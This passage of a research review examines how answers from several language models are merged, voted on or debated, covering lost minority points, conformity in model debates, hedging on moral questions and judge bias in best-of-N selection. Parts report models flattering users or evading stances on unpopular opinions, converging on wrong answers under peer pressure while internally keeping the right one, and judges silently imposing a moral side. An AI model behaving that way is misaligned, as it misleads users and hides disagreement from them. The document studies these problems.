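Some apparent contradictions are actually hard choices. Betz and Richardson's other example is Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. Its verdicts were that it is wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. These are inconsistent only if there must always be some option that isn't wrong. Kornhauser and Sager make a similar point about law, where two consistent rules can still place one landlord under conflicting obligations. An aggregator that removed every such conflict could make a moral question seem simpler than it is.

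No one appears to have published a measurement of how often merged long answers contradict themselves. The low win rate of merged answers in Maryanskyy's experiment doesn't measure this, because a judge can prefer one answer to another for many reasons. The closest figures are for unmerged answers from old models. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Llama2-70B-Chat on 1,500 factual questions. Even when the models could consult retrieved text, at least 10.6% of ChatGPT's answers and 16.0% of Llama 2's contained self-contradictions. Current models may do much better, and the figures don't show whether merging would raise or lower the rate.

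Measuring this for merged answers would require the same check on the drafts, since a merged answer may copy a contradiction from one of them. The check would also have to consider more than two claims at a time. *Beyond Correctness* requires its graders to find two specific passages that can't both be true. A grader who compared sentences two at a time would miss the contradiction in the answer to the worker, because "don't report" is compatible with "the harm is serious" and also with "nothing milder would work".

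## What happens to a point that only one draft makes?

Merging often loses a point that only one draft makes, but so does choosing one draft, which keeps all of that draft's lone points and loses those found only in the others. In the Everest example, no single draft has both Tenzing's name and the exact day. If a system picks one of three drafts at random, each lone point has a one-in-three chance of reaching the user, or one in five with five drafts. It is fairer to compare merging with these rates than to expect it to keep every lone point.

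### How many lone points survive?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, counted the survivors. Their system, Standard Council, merges in two steps and saves its notes in between:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answer the question independently.
2. An analyst, Grok 4.6, reads the three drafts and writes detailed notes. These cover what the task requires, what each draft claims, where the drafts agree or conflict, and their calculations and sources, and they end with an outline for the answer.
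3. A writer, also Grok 4.6, receives the question and the notes, but not the drafts, and writes the final answer.

The analyst's instructions are to keep useful points that appear in only one draft, explain why it leaves out unsupported claims, and not treat agreement as proof. But a detail from a draft can reach the final answer only if the analyst writes it down or the writer produces it independently.

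Wu and colleagues used the same 100 DRACO research tasks as OpenRouter's test of Fusion, but their models couldn't search the web, so the scores aren't comparable with OpenRouter's. A DeepSeek model that had written none of the answers graded each one on every criterion, from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). For comparison, Grok also merged the same three drafts in a single step and answered every question alone.

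| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash's draft | 62.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's draft | 64.81 |
| Direct merging, one step | 69.12 |
| Claude Opus 5's draft | 70.52 |
| Council | 70.98 |
| Oracle (best of the three drafts) | 72.35 |

The Council beat GPT's draft on 87 tasks and Gemini's on 86. It won 49 tasks against Claude's draft, lost 49 and tied two. Anyone who knew that Claude was the best of the three models would have gained almost nothing by merging in the other two drafts. Still, the Council's answer scored higher than the best of the three drafts on 42 tasks. Grok, which merged the drafts, was a much weaker writer on its own than the three models that wrote them, so a weak aggregator doesn't always reduce good drafts to its own level.

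To measure what survived merging, Wu and colleagues used the 3,519 criteria that describe something a good answer should contain. They counted a criterion as covered if the answer scored 3 or 4 on it, and grouped the criteria by how many drafts covered them. The last column below shows the calculated average result of picking a draft at random.

| Drafts covering the criterion | Number of criteria | Council (%) | Direct merging (%) | Random draft (%) |
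|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Two | 582 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| One | 419 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 33.3 |
| None | 933 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 |

The Council kept 214 of the 419 lone points, compared with about 140 for a random draft. Direct merging also kept more than a random draft, but fewer than the Council. In total, the Council covered 2,305 criteria, while a random draft would cover about 2,113. Points that two drafts shared account for more of that difference (111) than lone points do (74).

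However, a random pick is a weak baseline. Claude's drafts scored almost as high for desired content as the Council's answers, so always choosing Claude's draft would probably have kept more than a third of the points that only one draft made, and perhaps as many as the Council kept.

The figure of 51.1% covers only good lone points, because the criteria list only things worth having. It doesn't show how many bad ones the Council rightly dropped. Grading errors probably make the loss look worse than it was. If the judge wrongly credited one draft with a point that no draft made, that point was counted among the 419 even though the Council had nothing to keep. The Council still kept a larger share than the quarter that Azhar and Warren reported for good ideas from a single model, though the two teams measured different things.

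When models answer from documents, each draft leaves out part of what the documents contain, so some points are lost before merging begins. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) measures this loss on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. Accuracy was 65.6% when the aggregator read only the original evidence, 47.2% when it read only the drafts, and 65.7% when it read both. On another set, MultiHop, accuracy was 91.0% with the evidence alone, 74.7% with the drafts alone, and 80.7% with both, so adding the drafts to the evidence lowered accuracy there.

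### Do the analyst's notes help?

The Council scored 1.87 points higher than direct merging and kept more lone points. This suggests that writing notes first is worthwhile, but the evidence is weaker because the two methods may not always have used the same model to merge. The service that ran Grok gave every Council answer the version label "grok-4.6-build", while it labeled the direct merges "grok-4.6-build" on 68 tasks and "grok-4.6" on the other 32.

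On the 68 tasks with matching labels, direct merging scored 1.69 points higher and won 43 tasks to the Council's 20. The Council must therefore have been about 9.4 points ahead on the remaining 32, where it won 29 and lost three. Its whole advantage comes from these 32 tasks, on which the two methods may have used different versions of the model. Wu and colleagues split the tasks this way only after the experiment, and they don't know whether the two labels meant different models, so the reversal doesn't prove that notes are harmful. But it leaves little reason to believe that notes raise the score, especially since the Council's two steps produced three times as much text as direct merging. The same doubt applies to the gap between 51.1% and 43.7% across all 100 tasks.

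Readers can use the notes to trace a point that only one draft made into the final answer. One task was to analyze New Zealand's structural steel market. Only GPT's draft had a usable table of employment by year, while Claude's had the best account of how to estimate figures that official statistics don't provide. The analyst told the writer to present GPT's table "as a triangulation range, not official", and the final answer warned readers that the numbers were not taken directly from the national statistics agency.

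That answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for GPT's draft, 67.6 for Claude's and 58.9 for Gemini's. It got 3 for the employment figures, where GPT got 4, and full marks for the estimation method and for a stadium's opening year, which only GPT had given. Choosing GPT's draft would have kept the table and the opening year but lost most of the method. The warning was sensible because nobody checked whether the employment figures were true, but similar caution lowered the Council's score on an insurance task.

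### When is a lone point right?

Some points that only one draft makes, such as John Hunt's name, are wrong. The best evidence on how often a lone answer is right comes from questions with one correct answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers answered 1,754 questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, debated for two rounds and then voted.

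The vote split two to one on 686 questions, or 39.1%. The lone model was right on 175 of these, about one in four. Restoring all 175 would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, a gain of ten points. The difficulty is telling them apart from the rest, because every right majority that a system overturns cancels out one right minority that it restores. He and colleagues compared several ways of deciding:

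| Rule for split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Trained classifier decides | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Oracle | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

GPT-4o caught more of the cases where the minority was right than the classifier did, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that keeping the majority answer every time would have been better. He and colleagues think it shared the debaters' blind spots. It may also have overruled majorities too readily, since it did so on 164 questions.

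The classifier is much simpler than a language model and uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone model held its position, whether it brought new arguments, and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. Some features, including grades for the quality of the reasoning, came from GPT-4o, but removing all of these lowered the gain by only 0.3 points. The classifier worked best on grade-school mathematics, where it restored 11 of 16 correct minority answers and made no wrong reversals. On common-sense questions, it restored only three of 54.

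The gain of 1.7 points is probably slightly too high, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions. The best single threshold gave 1.1 points. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when a minority is right. AggLM learned to do so in mathematics through training. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that when a minority had the right answer, a model that read all the candidates and their reasons recovered it in 22% to 41% of cases. But GPT-4o recovered 40% in the debate experiment and still lowered accuracy, so a recovery rate is only useful alongside the number of correct majority answers lost.

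In theory, a lone answer should win when it comes from a much better model. Ai and colleagues prove that if models make mistakes independently, the best possible rule is a weighted vote. For a question with K options, a model with accuracy x gets the weight

$$w = \ln \frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The stronger model's answer should therefore outweigh that of two weaker ones, whose weights add up to 1.7. If the weaker models are right 80% of the time, their combined weight is 2.8, so their answer should outweigh the stronger model's. When all the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and a plain majority vote is the best rule.

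Ai and colleagues also examined a rule that works well with people, which picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than the group expected. This rule can favor a well-informed minority's answer over the majority's. They show that, with language models, the rule gives the right answer no bigger lead, on average, than a majority vote does. They suggest that models have less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in human crowds.

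Votes are only a partial guide to merging long answers, because most points that appear in only one draft don't contradict the others. The first Everest draft leaves out Tenzing but is consistent with his reaching the top, whereas "John Hunt" conflicts with both other drafts. An aggregator can add a compatible detail without rejecting anything in the other drafts, so there is less reason to require a majority.

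A merging method also can't trust a detail just because it is compatible with the other drafts. A claim that a model invents at random is unlikely to appear in a second draft, so invented claims tend to be lone points too. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) uses this pattern. Its method lines up the drafts with an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, then marks the text common to all of them and the proportion of drafts behind each variation. It uses these proportions to write a new answer with fewer invented claims while keeping details that complement each other. But counting drafts can't distinguish a true claim that appears in only one draft from an invented one. Telling them apart takes a source, a calculation or some other check from outside the drafts.

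### Do summaries of opinions leave out minorities?

Opinion questions may have no right answer, so what matters is whether readers learn that a view exists. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent individual opinions in summaries. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI has changed people's lives, the models summarized opinions from 1,000 people in the United States. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

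The participants had also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model's summaries scored lower for those who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07.

People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content. One participant, for example, valued AI for help with brewing kombucha. The average gaps for these opinions were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The groups found by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%, yet both were represented worse than everyone else. Random groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

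The finding therefore holds under more than one definition of a minority, but it depends on a scoring model whose ratings correlated with people's own at only about 0.48. Some gap is also reasonable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions should give less space to a view that two people hold than to one that 400 hold. The scores don't measure how much of the gap is fair.

### Does settling the positions first protect minorities?

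One proposed remedy is to take the decision about what to keep away from the model that writes the answer. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, did this with film reviews. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
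2. A formula combines the critics' ratings into one set of verdicts on the film.
3. A language model turns those verdicts into sentences, then into a short summary.

The formula picks the set of verdicts with the least total disagreement with the critics. This is the rule that List describes for choosing a consistent set of judgments, and in general it can include constraints that rule out contradictions. With film reviews, though, the aspects are separate and there are no such constraints. Let wⱼ be 1 if the verdict on aspect j is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let nⱼ⁺ and nⱼ⁻ be the numbers of critics who were positive and negative about it. With yes-or-no ratings, the total disagreement is

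$$D(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} \left[ w_j\, n_j^{-} + (1-w_j)\, n_j^{+} \right].$$

Each aspect adds its own term to the total, so the total is lowest when the verdict on every aspect follows the more popular side. Suppose 60 critics praise the acting and 34 criticize it. A positive verdict contradicts 34 critics and a negative one contradicts 60, so the method picks the positive verdict and drops the minority view before the model starts writing. In this setting, the method is a majority vote on each aspect, except when there is a tie, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting.

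The results fit this reading better than the paper's conclusion does. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten on several qualities, including how clearly they showed disagreement between critics. The comparison method was a version of Khairi and colleagues' Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and merges them directly.

| Model writing the summary | Disagreement score, direct merging | Disagreement score, positions first |
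|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Settling the positions first helped the two Llama models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. The Llama models had trouble with the task itself. In the paper's example, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary when they had to merge the reviews directly. Giving them seven short verdicts made the task much easier, but that is a different benefit from protecting minority views.

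The scores could be this high even if the method removes the dissenting critics. The summaries typically praise some aspects of a film and criticize others, and GPT-4.1 may have counted that contrast as disagreement between critics, even if a third of the critics disagreed with every verdict in the summary.

The fixed list of aspects also removes points that fit none of them. The paper's example is the film *The Words*. According to GPT-5's direct summary, critics mostly found the film muddled but gave some praise to Jeremy Irons, the visuals and the music. None of the aspects in the seven-aspect method covered music, so its summary could not include the praise for it.

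Deciding on positions before writing does let anyone check the verdicts. To protect minority views as well, the method would have to pass on more than the winning side. It could show the writer that 60 of 94 critics praised the acting, and keep a separate list of points that fit none of the seven aspects.

### What if the drafts see one another first?

In the methods described so far, except in the experiment by He and colleagues, the drafts stay independent until they are voted on or merged. Some systems have models read and discuss each other's answers first, in the hope that good arguments will win. This discussion can remove points that only one draft makes before an aggregator sees them.

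Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. They first judged each one alone. Then each model read the other six verdicts, with short excerpts of the reasoning, and judged again, for three rounds. On the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, the results were:

| Round | Unanimous verdicts (%) | Majority correct (%) |
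|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5 | 91.8 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 92.4 |

One round of debate removed almost all disagreement but barely changed the accuracy. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of these, which could have warned a user. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

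Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running some tests on the code. Before the debate, this corrected the panel's verdict on two pieces of code. After one round, a single vote could still have changed two verdicts, but the test result matched the majority on both, so the replacement changed nothing. After the second round, no verdict was close enough for a single vote to change it.

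Much of the increase in agreement occurred even without debate. When Shu asked the models to take a careful second look without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in a full debate. It rose 92% as much when they saw the other verdicts but not the reasoning. So a system can lose much of its disagreement just by asking each model to revise its own draft before merging.

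The exact figures come from fairly easy cases. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one model's reply was unusable, and the dropped pieces were more often contested. In a smaller test on mathematics, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round.

Models also agree with each other more than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a model that started from that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. Groups run on a DeepSeek model did so 85.2% of the time in its ordinary mode and 95.6% when it reasoned first. With a reworded version of the puzzle, 74% of all the reasoning groups agreed on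 a wrong answer. Hiding the other members' messages cut agreement from 87% to 31% in the ordinary mode, but only from 100% to 91% in the reasoning mode, which again suggests that some models converge without pressure from others.

Debate doesn't have to end this way. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 39.1% of the votes were still split after two rounds. Each model had a role, and one model's instructions stressed resisting conformity. That may have preserved some disagreement, although the models and questions were also different.

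A model that changes its answer may still hold traces of the old one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model switched to that answer, the researchers looked for the original middle step with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing.

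In Qwen3.5-4B, the original middle step ranked among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name. The gap was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and only 3 for Llama. Llama's gap rose to 25 points when the researchers hid its earlier answer, so these models could work out the correct middle step again from the question while giving the majority's answer. Strengthening the original step inside the two Qwen models sometimes restored the right answer, but doing so had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

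Ni and Zou note that a model can represent an idea without believing it. The traces in a model's internal activity also don't reliably recover lost answers. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on their internal activity after the first round was no more accurate than a vote on what they said. For Qwen3.5-4B, the internal vote was 71% accurate and the vote on what the copies said was 76% accurate. It is simpler to save every draft before the models see one another's work or revise their own, and to give the aggregator those originals.

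## Do merged answers to moral questions hedge?

No published study appears to have merged a set of draft answers to a moral question, chosen one of the same drafts, and compared how firmly the two results answer the question. The indirect evidence is mixed. Averaging can turn a sharp split into a weak verdict, and in one traced case an aggregator left out recommendations that its drafts had given. But models that discuss a dilemma often reach firmer verdicts, and a judge comparing two moral arguments usually favors one.

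### Three answers that sound alike

Suppose a user writes: "My friend has just self-published a novel and wants to know what I think. I found it dull. Is it all right to say I liked it?" Two drafts accept a kind lie, because the book is already out. The third rejects it, because the friend asked for an honest opinion. A merged answer could express doubt in at least three ways:

- **Justified uncertainty.** "It depends on why your friend is asking. If your friend is planning a second book, tell the truth, because it will help. If this is just a celebration, a kind lie does little harm."
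- **A fair report of disagreement.** "Two of the three answers I compared accept a kind lie, because the book is already out. The other rejects it because your friend wanted honesty. I find the case for the lie stronger."
- **Hedging.** "Honesty and kindness both matter, and people see this differently. Only you can decide what is right for your friendship."

The uncertain answer identifies a missing fact and gives a verdict for each possibility. The report of disagreement explains who disagrees and why. The hedged answer drops both verdicts without giving a reason for doubt, and the user learns nothing.

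Whether an answer hedges therefore depends on the drafts as well as the wording. If all three drafts had ended with "only you can decide", the aggregator would not have weakened their position by repeating it. Disagreement between the drafts can also be a reason for doubt, particularly if they come from different models and each is well argued. In that case the merged answer should mention the disagreement so that the user can judge how much doubt it justifies.

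### Why hedging is hard to count

Counting cautious words measures hedging poorly in moral text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed about 164,000 explanations of moral judgments and removed "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from its list of hedges. In a random sample of 200 uses of these words, none was a true hedge. About two thirds asserted a verdict, as in "Your reaction is reasonable". Hedged forms such as "seems reasonable" were much rarer.

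An LLM judge can take context into account, but it needs a definition of hedging, and the definitions conflict. Under the five-point scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026), any opposing argument or caveat counts as hedging, so the fair report about the novel would score as hedged despite its clear verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) treats phrases such as "I think" and "it depends" as desirable, because they make the other person less inclined to argue.

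Some evasive answers contain no cautious words. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined replies that took no stance on unpopular opinions. Some engaged only with the least disputed part of the user's post, and others turned to the user's feelings. GPT-5 sometimes changed the subject with an open-ended question.

The drafts may also hedge before they are merged. According to *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models' answers commonly emphasized that reasonable people can disagree, though some models gave a decision more readily than others. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), where each question involved two patients who needed a transplant, models gave indecisive answers far less often than people did. How much models hedge seems to depend on the model and the type of question, so a high rate of hedging in merged answers would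 show little about merging unless it were compared with the rate in the drafts.

### What averaging does to a split

Averaging numerical ratings avoids List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, but it creates a different problem. Suppose each draft about the novel rates the lie from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. The ratings are 6, 6 and 1, and their average is

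$$\frac{6+6+1}{3} \approx 4.3,$$

which is close to neutral. No draft held that view. Two thought the lie clearly acceptable and one thought it completely wrong. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 also average 4.3, although those drafts agree that the question is close.

Rounding the average to 4 would lose even the slight lean towards accepting the lie. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) describes representations that lose less, including one that keeps the proportion of ratings at each level. For the novel, those proportions would show that two thirds of the drafts found the lie acceptable and one third found it completely wrong. A writer could use them to report the disagreement fairly, which would be impossible with only the average of 4.3.

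The instructions given to a language model that merges text can have an effect similar to averaging. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) includes a merging prompt that forbids the aggregator from adding new substance. If the drafts disagree and their text doesn't settle the matter, the aggregator must "omit the claim or mark it as uncertain". This rule is sensible for a disputed date, but moral drafts often disagree about how much a reason matters, and nothing in their text may settle that. The aggregator would then have to drop the verdict or weaken it.

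Even an accurate record of the drafts' disagreement may not reflect how much people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) pooled several models' verdicts on 1,618 personal dilemmas and compared the share that found each act acceptable with the share of people on an online advice forum who did. The average gap was 0.22, smaller than the 0.25 of the best single models, but it rose to about 0.3 on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly. If people split 50 to 50, a gap of that size means the models split about 80 to 20. An aggregator given five such drafts would often find only one dissenting draft, or none.

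### Weighting the models by reliability

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, developed an alternative to averaging. They had models rate the narrator's behavior in 42,501 personal dilemmas from the same forum, on a scale from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable). Each model rated each dilemma once under each of five moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties.

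The method assumes that every act has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, under each outlook. It describes each model with two bell curves, one for the ratings it tends to give acceptable acts and one for unacceptable acts. The curves stop at 0 and 1 because ratings can't go beyond those limits, which is why statisticians call them truncated normal distributions. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the method estimates them and the curves together:

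1. Start with a guess about each model's two curves.
2. Use the curves to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable.
3. Redraw the curves using those probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

If model m gives the rating aₘ, and f₁ and f₀ are the heights of its "acceptable" and "unacceptable" curves at that rating, the combined probability is

$$\gamma = \frac{\prod_m f_1(a_m)}{\prod_m f_1(a_m) + \prod_m f_0(a_m)}.$$

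A model has more influence if its two curves are narrow and far apart, because its rating is then stronger evidence about the label. GPT-4o-mini's curves were centered on 0.66 and 0.42, and Llama 2 13B's on 0.53 and 0.40, so GPT-4o-mini had more influence.

The method can give a much firmer result than an average. On its scale, the ratings of 6, 6 and 1 become 0.83, 0.83 and 0, which average 0.56. With the curves Yuan and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, the formula gives a 98% probability that the lie is acceptable if Claude gave the 1, 95% if GPT-3.5 did, and 65% if GPT-4o-mini did.

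These probabilities measure how sure the method is about a yes-or-no label, not how acceptable the lie is, and several mild ratings can combine into near certainty. If those three models and Llama 2 13B all gave a rating of 0.6, the merged probability would be about 99%. Multiplying the curves also assumes that the models' errors are independent for a given label. Models trained on similar text probably share some errors, which would make the probabilities too extreme.

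To test the new method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. With plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the consensus more than any real model did, under all five outlooks. The real models' ratings were mostly moderate, so a random 0 or 1 often determined which side of 0.5 the average fell on. With the new method, the fake model had little influence, and the real models' agreement with the consensus hardly changed.

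Resistance to noise doesn't guarantee fair treatment of dissent. The method estimates each model's reliability from the ratings alone, so it could give little weight to a model with an unusual but well-reasoned moral view. Yuan and colleagues try to distinguish alternative views from misunderstandings by retraining. After they adjusted how Llama 2 13B represents the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", it agreed more with the other models' consensus. Its F1 score on deontology, a measure of agreement out of 100, rose from 38 to 59. They take such improvement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but the model may agree more simply because it was trained to imitate the consensus.

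The retraining failed with four Llama models, which agreed less with one another, and the target model's scores fell. Yuan and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method did not create a consensus where none existed.

In a small comparison with people on 400 dilemmas, the combined verdicts matched human ones only 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, when guessing between two equally common verdicts would match 50%. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on cases that people found totally moral or totally immoral. Yuan and colleagues concede that what makes one moral consensus "better" than another "remains an open question". Their method can avoid lukewarm average verdicts, but there is no agreed way to test whether its firmer verdicts are better.

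### A verdict that disappeared in merging

The clearest sign of possible hedging comes from a practical question rather than a moral one. Wu and colleagues gave their Council, which merges three drafts using an analyst's notes, a research task about insurance for investigative journalism in the Balkans. The merged answer scored lower than at least two of the drafts on whether a budget of 15,000 euros was enough, and lower than two on ranking the insurers. Each criterion was scored out of 4.

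| | GPT's draft | Gemini's draft | Claude's draft | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the insurers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Settles whether the budget is enough | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Overall score | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 57.4 |

The final answer didn't rank the insurers because, according to the notes, the analyst excluded any claim that Hiscox or Chubb was "best" unless someone had compared the wording of their policies. Nobody had, because none of the models could search the web. The answer gave advice on how to buy a policy instead. This looks more like justified caution than hedging, and Claude's draft scored no better on the ranking.

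The budget verdict is closer to hedging. Gemini's and Claude's drafts both got full marks, while the judge criticized the merged answer for its repeated uncertainty about whether the money would buy comprehensive cover. But the analyst had emphasized the conditions under which the budget might be enough, and if those conditions mattered, the two confident drafts should have included them. The scores don't show whether they mattered, because the criteria reward a definite answer and nobody checked actual insurance prices.

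Wu and colleagues picked this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often merging weakens a verdict. It does show how a reasonable rule, leaving out whatever can't be verified, could cause trouble with moral questions. Someone can check a comparison of two insurance policies by reading them, but can't look up whether a kind lie is acceptable. An aggregator that applied the rule to every verdict would include almost nothing about the novel.

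### Choosing can impose a side

Choosing one draft avoids this kind of weakening, but the chooser may have moral preferences of its own. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether models stay neutral on questions that divide people. Their questions included 143 moral dilemmas, along with political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, took on each of four roles:

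- As a writer, the model answered the question and could call it debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it compared a short argument for each side and could declare a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

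The models were generally most neutral when writing. Their neutrality fell most when they judged two arguments side by side, and every model showed this drop. On moral dilemmas, nearly all of them were also less neutral in debates, while results for pointwise judging varied by model. How often a debate judge declared a tie depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were arguing.

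A judge may have preferred one argument for its writing rather than its moral position, since the judging criteria were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. Radharapu and colleagues alternated the order of the two sides and limited the length of the arguments, which removes some other explanations. The models' neutrality as writers also depended partly on the prompt. In early trials, GPT-4o often took a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

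If the finding holds for newer models, best-of-N could change the moral advice that people receive without anyone noticing. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts accept the kind lie, and the judge always prefers a draft that rejects it. With five independent drafts, the chance that at least one rejects the lie is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

So 92% of users would be told that the lie is wrong, although most drafts accept it. Each answer would be clear and consistent, and users couldn't tell from it that the judge had rejected drafts with the opposite verdict. Real judges are less one-sided, but drawing more drafts gives any preference more chances to take effect. A balanced draft might also win if the pool contained one, but Radharapu and colleagues didn't test that, because both of their arguments had to defend a side.

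An aggregator can also impose a side. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, gave four leading models dilemmas with one reason for an act and one against it. Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since each model answered each version only once. Still, an aggregator's verdict might depend on whether it first reads a draft in favor of an act or one against it. Khairi and colleagues found a similar effect on wording, with earlier drafts supplying more of the merged text.

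### Groups of models often harden their verdicts

Experiments have mostly found that groups of models don't drift towards the middle when they discuss a dilemma, although such drift might be expected if merging several views naturally softened them.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of the model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

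Groups were more willing to accept such acts. The pooled effect was 0.31 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.36 times as high for groups. A model that would rate an act 5 or higher half the time when working alone would do so about 58% of the time in a group.

The increase came from personal dilemmas, in which someone harms another person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. The effect was 0.594, enough to raise 50% to about 64%. Impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch to kill one person and save several, showed no significant change. All six models shifted on the personal dilemmas, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three.

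Human groups also become more utilitarian, and earlier research attributes this to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to look for the cause in models, and found that it varied:

- GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large.
- QwQ, a reasoning model, favored the best overall outcome more consistently, whether or not that broke a rule.
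- Llama 3.3 also tended to favor the best outcome, but sometimes became more accepting of the worst one.

The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the shift. For example, the paper reports that groups gave more equal weight to everyone's welfare overall, but its separate estimates for most of the models show the opposite. The shift may also not require a group. Unlike the groups, the models working alone didn't have six rounds in which to reconsider, and in Shu's experiment on computer code, a second look without seeing any other verdicts produced most of the increase in agreement that a full debate did.

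*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) used larger groups and a wider mix of models. Each group of six discussed 90 moral statements for four rounds, and the researchers averaged the final ratings. Some groups were six copies of one model, and others had one copy of each of six models. The prompt also told models answering alone that they belonged to a group, so a difference in instructions can't explain the results.

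The groups' ratings often differed from what the single models' ratings would predict. Sometimes they moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the models had reinforced one another. A judge model also classified the reasons the models gave for their answers. In groups of copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku cited agreement with the others in about 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

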